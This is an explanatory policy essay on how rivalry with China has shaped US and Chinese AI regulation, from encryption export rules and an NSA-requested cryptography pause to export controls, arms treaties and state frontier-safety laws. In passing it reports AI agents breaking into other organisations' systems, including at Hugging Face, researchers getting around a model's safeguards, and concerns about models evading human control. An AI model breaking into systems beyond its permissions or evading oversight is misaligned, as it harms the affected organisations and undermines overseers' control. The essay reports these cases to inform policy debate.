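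Companies could sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but a software company with foreign customers had to make two versions of its product or sell the weak one to everybody. The usual limit for mass-market exports was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values, but many Americans used the 40-bit version because it was easier to get.

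The export rules, meant to make foreign messages easier to read, therefore also made some Americans less secure. The damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using leftover export-grade keys.

The controls restricted researchers as well as companies. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed two to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls, and the case ended in 2003 without a final appeals ruling. The Progressive's case and the customer lawsuit over the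 June 2026 order to Anthropic also ended before the courts settled the limits of the government's power.

Bernstein's argument could matter for AI if the government tried to stop a lab from publishing model weights. Courts might treat weights differently from source code, though, because people don't write or read them.

### The pause in cryptography research

In 2026 the government's interest in code-breaking came to involve the AI labs. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, urged organizations to move to newer encryption standards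 that do not have these weaknesses.

By then the NSA had privately asked the labs to stop this research. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it, and one of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause, but wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

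Rivalry was part of the motive. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The NSA has also proposed that people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry hold security clearances, and that the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If they were, they could work much like the rules on restricted data. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

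The pause had delayed this research at Anthropic by nearly two months, according to the same report, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Officials were therefore willing to accept a substantial delay at home, at least in one field. Whether the delay helps the United States against China depends on how China would learn about the weaknesses. If Chinese labs could learn of them only by theft, stopping the work leaves less to steal. If they could find the weaknesses themselves within a few months, the pause mainly delays Americans in finding and fixing them. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and expects foreign companies to do the research anyway. He is using a version of the race argument against a restriction that rivalry helped to produce.

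Some of these measures could benefit the public. Safeguards that stop customers from developing attacks would hinder American thieves as well as Chinese spies, and would give banks and websites time to upgrade. The proposed first look is harder to defend as a public benefit, because an agency that breaks codes would learn of a weakness before anyone else could fix it.

VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If officials did this to prevent harm to Americans, the federal government has intervened more for safety than the public record suggests. But when interventions are secret, other labs have no standard to follow and outsiders cannot tell what is being protected.

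### Reports on training runs and safety tests

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on certain powerful models they were training or planned to train. This was the closest the federal government came to a standing safety duty for frontier labs. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government mobilize industry and lets it demand information about industries that matter for national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

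The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure BIS later used in the AI Diffusion Rule. It was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report how they protected their training runs and model weights from theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters. Commerce began collecting this information in January 2024.

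In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it planned, within six months, to do a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s, based on the chip's dense 16-bit speed. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

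Rivalry was the legal basis for the requirement and part of the reason for it. BIS wanted to know whether the defense industry could rely on American models and whether foreign adversaries could steal them. But the executive order also addressed models that could help non-experts make biological weapons or could evade human control. Those dangers would remain if China gave up AI, so the requirement was at least partly a response to risks from American models themselves.

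The reporting requirement was still a weak safety rule. A company had to report any relevant tests it ran, but the order did not set a score the model had to reach. If a model gave detailed help with a biological weapon, the company could have told Commerce and released the model anyway. The report might have led officials to act, but they would have needed some other power to block the release.

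President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, and three days later issued a new one that called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. BIS never finalized its proposal. Rivalry was part of the justification for ending the reports, as it had been for requiring them less than 15 months earlier.

### Limits on investment in China

Since January 2, 2025, the Treasury Department has restricted investment in Chinese AI companies by US persons, including American citizens living abroad. The rules forbid certain investments in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or one intended for military or mass-surveillance use. For other models trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

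DeepSeek's V3 shows how the thresholds work. A common estimate of training computation is 6 times the number of parameters in use at once times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For V3, that is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Based on computing power alone, an American fund could legally have bought a stake in a company developing such a model, but it would have had to notify Treasury. The investment would have been illegal if the company had planned a model that used four times as much computing power.

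These limits impose real duties on US investors. A fund has to investigate what a Chinese company is building before it invests, and willful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. But the limits target China's AI industry, which would lose American money and the contacts and management advice that come with it. A US lab has to follow the rules only if it makes such an investment itself, for example by forming a joint venture in Shanghai. The limits therefore fit the claim that rivalry produces rules aimed abroad, and they do nothing to make American models safer.

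### Treaties that limited both sides

Rivals have sometimes agreed to accept the same limits. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty bound the governments, and through them the laboratories that designed their weapons.

Fallout was a major reason for the treaty. Radioactive material from tests in the atmosphere was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. A government could have protected its people from the fallout of its own tests by stopping alone, but neither superpower was willing to stop for long without the other. Both suspended testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion in history.

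Each side could monitor the other's tests from outside its borders. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris, and American satellites launched from October 1963 onward could detect explosions high in the atmosphere or in space. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for small earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore left underground tests legal as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

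That exception limited the treaty's effect on the weapons programs. Of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States has conducted, most took place underground after it signed the treaty. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was fairly shallow as arms control, because the laboratories could keep developing new weapons. It did more for public health, since the signatories stopped adding to the fallout.

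The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could each defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, until they cut the limit to one area in 1974. They also agreed not to develop or test defenses based at sea, in the air or in space, so the treaty restricted each country's own weapons developers as well as its armed forces. The two governments reasoned that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles. They also left most of their own people undefended so that neither side would be tempted to strike first.

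Both sides could verify this treaty by satellite because the radars that guide interceptors are enormous. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide from them, and a joint commission handled disputes. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002.

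The US–China AI talks of 2026 have produced much less, since neither government promised to limit its own developers. Their incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, or their 1971 agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Each came less than a year before a treaty with real limits. Two examples are too few to show that such agreements lead to treaties, but they do show that a treaty can follow one.

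Limits on AI would be harder to verify than those in either treaty. Analysts can estimate a data center's power use from satellite photographs, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training a dangerous new model or serving customers. The governments would probably need inspectors or tamper-resistant records from the chips. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a few inspections a year, so they settled for banning the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance.

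### China's rules for its own developers

China has regulated its AI companies throughout its rivalry with the United States. It adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that companies must complete a security assessment and filing before a public launch, show the filing number on their products and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules and can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

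A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for the assessment. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The US federal government has never required an American lab to meet thresholds like these before releasing a model.

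These rules are partly censorship. The standard lists 31 risks, and the first eight are grouped as violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, though that group also includes terrorism and pornography. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Most of the list therefore resembles what a consumer protection agency elsewhere might cover. Officials may not enforce every item equally, however, and political content is probably a high priority because the enforcer is also China's internet censor.

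The rules also exempt much AI development. A company does not need the assessment if it trains a model for its own use or offers it only outside China. A Chinese lab can therefore build a more capable model without waiting for approval, and needs to satisfy the censors only when it wants Chinese customers. The final 2023 measures were looser than the draft, which would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate.

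These rules came mainly from Beijing's desire for domestic control, not from rivalry with the United States. Beijing was regulating online speech long before it regulated chatbots. The Chinese case therefore shows that a motive other than rivalry can be strong enough for a government to restrict its own developers, even when that delays some product launches. It does not show that protecting the public from harm would be a strong enough motive in Washington.

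### How rarely rivalry produced safety rules

| Case | Who had to comply | Role of rivalry | What the rule mainly protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone with nuclear information or material | Fear of Soviet spying | Secrets, with some safety duties |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants | Fear that enemies would copy inventions | Secrets |
| Encryption export rules | Software companies and researchers | Desire to read foreign messages | Intelligence gathering |
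| Cryptography pause | AI labs, by request | Fear of Chinese theft | Secrets and internet users |
| Training reports | AI labs | Source of the legal power and part of the motive | Defense industry and the public |
| Investment limits | US investors | Main motive | The US lead |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Governments and weapons laboratories | Neither side would stop for long alone | Public health |
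| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Governments and weapons laboratories | Fear of an arms race | Stability between the two sides |
| China's AI rules | Providers of public AI services | Little | Political control and consumers |

Rivalry can produce rules that bind at home as well as rules aimed abroad. The secrecy rules were mostly aimed abroad, by the definition used here, because they were meant to keep knowledge from foreigners. But the Atomic Energy Act also stopped American companies from making fissionable material. The training reports applied at home too, as did the treaties under which the United States limited its own weapons programs.

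The eight American cases give much better support to the weaker claim, that rivalry seldom produces safety rules. Protecting the public from the country's own technology was a main purpose of only the test ban and, in part, the training reports. The test ban depended on the rival accepting the same limits, and the reports did not stop a lab from releasing anything. The nuclear safety standards of 1946 are a smaller exception, written for material the government already owned.

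These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often rivalry leads to a particular kind of rule. They do suggest that rivalry leads a country to restrict its own people when a rival could steal or copy what they know, when the government wants to find out what its industry can do, or when the rival accepts the same limit. A test to stop a chatbot from harming American teenagers meets none of those conditions, so support for it would have to come from something other than rivalry.

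## What the controls imply for safety regulation of US developers

The chip controls can encourage people who want safety rules for American AI developers in two ways. The government has already regulated one part of the AI industry, so perhaps it can regulate another. If the controls keep China behind, American labs may also have time to be careful.

### Does regulating chip sellers show that regulating labs is feasible?

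Since 2022 the US government has imposed detailed technical rules for AI hardware on some of the world's richest companies and kept the rules in force, with many revisions, under two presidents. This does not by itself show that a safety law for AI developers is feasible.

That conclusion ignores who bears the burden of each rule. BIS wrote the chip controls to weaken Chinese companies, which have no US voters to support them. In the United States, chip designers and toolmakers lost sales, while the AI labs lost little and may have gained both chips and customers. A mandatory safety test would burden the labs directly. The people it protected might never learn which attack or accident it had prevented, so they would have less reason to lobby for it.

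In 2026, the government was more willing to impose a costly duty on companies that supply China than to set up a voluntary process for US AI developers. In May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have set up a voluntary process, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke with Trump in the hours before the ceremony. Trump postponed it and told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to get in the way of that lead". In November, BIS issued the remote access rule, which quickly disrupted billions of dollars of business for chip sellers and cloud companies.

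The chip controls show that officials can write technical rules for an industry that changes as fast as AI, which opponents of regulation often doubt. BIS measured a chip's computing power with a formula that any vendor could apply, and when Nvidia redesigned its chips to pass the test, BIS rewrote the test within a year, over the objections of one of the most valuable companies in the world. Nvidia later regained some of what it had lost when the government approved sales of the H20 and then the H200, so a large company that fails to stop a rule may still get it loosened a few years later.

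Safety regulators would have a harder measurement problem. A vendor can calculate a chip's TPP from its design, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it will help build a weapon, and tests miss things. Anthropic and the government spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers found a way around some of them. OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation leaves much of this problem unsolved. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors.

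### Spending a lead on caution

The second kind of encouragement comes mainly from Dario Amodei and Anthropic. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Amodei argued that export controls could create a "security buffer". If democracies were one or two years ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to learn to diagnose dangerous models before building more powerful ones. Amodei thought geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible if the two sides were level.

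Anthropic's *2028* paper gives the lead a similar role. In its favorable scenario, American labs release powerful new models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI. By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use extra time more directly, for safety research. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are far more informative than earlier ones. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

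How much delay a lead can pay for depends on how much Chinese labs copy. Let *G* be the number of months by which American labs would lead if Chinese labs copied nothing from them. Let *c* be the share of that gap that Chinese labs close by copying, and *d* the delay that a domestic safety rule causes. Then

lead = (1 − *c*)(*G* − *d*)

The seven-month lead in the table's first row matches Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap. The other numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the government insists on staying six months ahead.

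| Situation | *G* | *c* | Lead with no delay | Lead after a six-month delay | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current controls | 10.5 | 1/3 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tighter chip controls | 18 | 1/3 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Tighter chip controls, no distillation | 18 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Tighter chip controls, stolen weights | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

Under current controls, the government could accept a delay of only six or seven weeks. Tighter chip controls would raise that to nine months, and stopping distillation would add another three. If distillation continues, a six-month delay shortens the American lead by only four months, because Chinese labs also have to wait longer for new American models to copy. Theft is much worse, because it closes the whole gap at once, and the gap reopens only when American labs build something better. Holding back a finished model for testing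 also gives spies longer to steal it before anyone has benefited, so a government that wants more time for safety needs to protect model weights as well as restrict chips.

Amodei's plan is ambitious. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety research. American labs could use up the entire lead if they alone slowed down by that much, so his plan ends with global coordination, in which China would slow down too.

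A slowdown by one company gains much less time. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. A rule would have to cover all the leading American labs to delay the American frontier by six months.

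Even then, the public would be protected from some dangers only until China caught up. Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, and Anthropic notes that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. If Chinese labs are 12 months behind and publish a model that can help attackers, holding back the equivalent American model for 18 months prevents that kind of misuse for only 12 months. This time limit does not apply in the same way to an accident inside an American lab, which could happen long before China had a comparable model.

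### Would anyone spend the lead that way?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, Amodei suggested that a country could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems. If so, a month's delay now could grow into a much longer one. Anthropic ended its 2028 paper with three recommendations: close the gaps in chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of them would slow an American lab, though Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in a separate document a month later.

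Competition among American companies is a further obstacle. In the interpretability essay, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down even within democracies, given how much money AI could make, and compared the attempt to trying to "stop a freight train with your toe". A lead over China does not reduce the pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other. Defenders of the argument can reply that the lead therefore has to be combined with a law. Export controls would let American labs slow down without falling behind China, and the law would require all of them to do so.

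Amodei's own change of mind suggests that the size of the US lead over China may matter less than the argument assumes. In early 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and favored only disclosure rules. By late 2026 Amodei wanted binding tests and a slower pace, although the lead does not seem to have grown; Bessent had put it at three to six months in April. The reasons Amodei gave were AI's growing role in building its successors and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. One executive's views are thin evidence about governments, but fear of the technology did more to change Amodei's mind than a comfortable lead over China did.

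Denying China chips may also make it harder to reach the agreement that Amodei's last step requires. Beijing has less reason to discuss limits with a government that is openly trying to keep it behind. The Decoder, a technology news site, described Amodei's plan for an alliance of democracies as Cold War logic. Anthropic instead expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Neither view has been properly tested. The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 while the chip controls were in force, so controls do not rule out talks. But China has not yet been asked to give anything up in the dialogue, and the United States has since tightened the controls.

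Anthropic, which makes this argument, filed a draft for a stock market listing in June 2026 and stands to make money from a longer American lead. That is a reason to check its estimates of the lead against other people's. Its support for rules that could hurt its business is also relevant. It has promised substantial money to promote a law that would let the government block its models, though such a law might burden smaller rivals more. The greater risk is that Congress will follow the advice to tighten export controls, which would benefit the labs, without passing a safety law.

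### Could a safety regulator use the export machinery?

If Congress did want to regulate American labs, it could borrow some of BIS's methods, such as the use of a training compute threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule and President Biden's reporting order both used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which is now in a California safety law. Labs can estimate a training run's size before they start, so they know whether a rule will apply.

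A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, developers could match it with about 6 × 10^24. The new model could be equally dangerous but fall far below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but the rules would then cover many more companies. It makes more sense to use computing power to decide which models to test, and test results to decide what their developers may do.

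Customer checks would add less. They could help the government find a new developer if cloud providers kept records on their largest domestic customers, but some developers use their own data centers. xAI trains models in one it owns in Memphis. Google also uses largely its own chips, so there may be no cloud provider or chip vendor with a customer to report. BIS needs such checks because the companies it worries about are abroad and may hide behind intermediaries, whereas an agency regulating US developers could require the handful at the frontier to report.

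Chips that report their location would have a similar weakness. The usual idea is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within a millisecond can be no more than 100 kilometers from the server. This would expose a chip sold to Malaysia and smuggled to Shenzhen. But a safety regulator needs to know what a chip in Texas is training, and the check would confirm only its location.

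Licensing would be the most powerful tool to borrow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

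The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk, or reverse it afterwards. As with a chip export, the company would need to satisfy the government before going ahead. But releasing a model would trigger this requirement wherever the model's users lived.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) cannot supply that trigger, because a Texas lab that offers a dangerous model only to Americans is not exporting anything. The act's power over US persons who support certain weapons programs might apply to an American who knowingly helps build a biological weapon, but it is poorly suited to a company that releases a general-purpose model that a stranger later misuses.

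Using export rules to address a safety problem also restricts the wrong people. During the June 2026 order to Anthropic, a commenter complained that Canadians could not use the American models while the chips used to make such models could still go to China (comment circulated with Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*).

A safety regulator acting under ECRA would also face very few procedural limits. Congress exempted most actions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to invite public comment and lets courts review their decisions. The exemption may be reasonable when BIS has to stop a shipment quickly, but it is riskier when the government decides which American companies may release their products, because officials could punish a company they dislike. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that a federal judge had already found that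 the Defense Department unconstitutionally abused its power when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei has proposed protections against political favoritism, which Congress would have to write into a new law.

### What Washington asked of the labs

Twelve days after postponing the executive order in May, Trump signed a different version on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and to work with officials on selecting those partners.

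Section 3(c) of the order bars using this process to create a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order rules out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI while setting up the framework for one. A licensing agency would need a test, a threshold and a review period, and officials now had all three but lacked the power to refuse approval.

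*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. By then the companies had seen the export order against Anthropic and heard the BIS chief's warning to labs that did not cooperate. Labs were therefore less free to decline than the June 2 order implied.

Trump went on to ask the labs for broader promises. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

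- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

These promises address dangers that the companies' own models would pose even if China had no AI industry. They cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the companies also agreed to keep their models from breaking into other people's systems, as models from three of the signatories had recently done.

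But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

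The accord set no dates, so in December the administration and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
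| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, because the audit has no completion deadline. The auditor might also start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit, and those standards are the company's own. Missing a deadline carries no set penalty, though a company that misled customers about its safety practices could face a consumer protection case.

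Chip sellers got very different treatment that autumn. The remote access rule also had a deadline, but the government set that one by law and backed it with the threat of losing future chips.

### What three states required

Binding safety duties on American labs have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

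Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

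Supporters of these laws mostly argued that they would protect the public. California's legislature cited hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the states were acting because the federal government had failed to. Anthropic supported all three laws, and Amodei said this was because disclosure would help the public and scientists see new risks as they appeared. These reasons all concern American models and don't depend on what China does.

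The largest labs were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so at first the law mostly made it harder for them to stop. A single $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company above the threshold. A lab that had concealed an incident might worry more about the publicity. Illinois's audits should matter more, because an outsider will check the labs' work. But none of the three laws requires a lab to get state approval before releasing a model.

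Governors vetoed or weakened stricter bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act, but Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law.

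The fifth step of the argument that rivalry yields only rules aimed abroad is that no other motive is strong enough to produce binding federal rules on developers. These state laws cannot refute a claim about Congress, but they show that concern for the public can produce binding rules on developers at the state level. California is an especially useful case because its legislators passed a law despite having more jobs and tax revenue to lose than most members of Congress, since many of the leading labs are based there.

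The state laws are weaker evidence that this concern can prevail when a rule would substantially delay the labs, because these laws barely delay them. The failure of the stricter bills also suggests that rivalry with China is not the only obstacle to such rules. Governors are not responsible for the national lead, yet two of them rejected limits on release, and Newsom's stated reason was the design of the bill. If the same resistance appears in Congress, we should hesitate to attribute all of it to rivalry.

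### Federal attempts to override the states

Since Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. That law covers decisions about things like jobs and loans, so the case does not directly threaten the three frontier safety laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them. Congress can override them, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption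 of state laws* (2026).

In return for freezing state laws, the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than Illinois will, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and one safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

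The fifth step leaves out a motive for the bargain behind the draft. AI companies would prefer one national law to a different law in each state, and some may accept federal duties to get it. Similarly, carmakers came to support federal emissions standards in the 1960s partly because California had begun to set its own. Each new state law makes a single federal law more attractive to AI companies, so state laws can lead to a federal safety law even if most members of Congress care more about China than about accidents.

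The terms of the bargain would determine whether the fifth step holds. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American labs would have fewer safety duties than before, much as the step predicts. Mandatory federal audits would instead bind developers for reasons that have little to do with rivalry. They would be stronger evidence against the step if a lab had to pass one before releasing a model, since an audit every six months need not delay a release. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the November 2026 midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.
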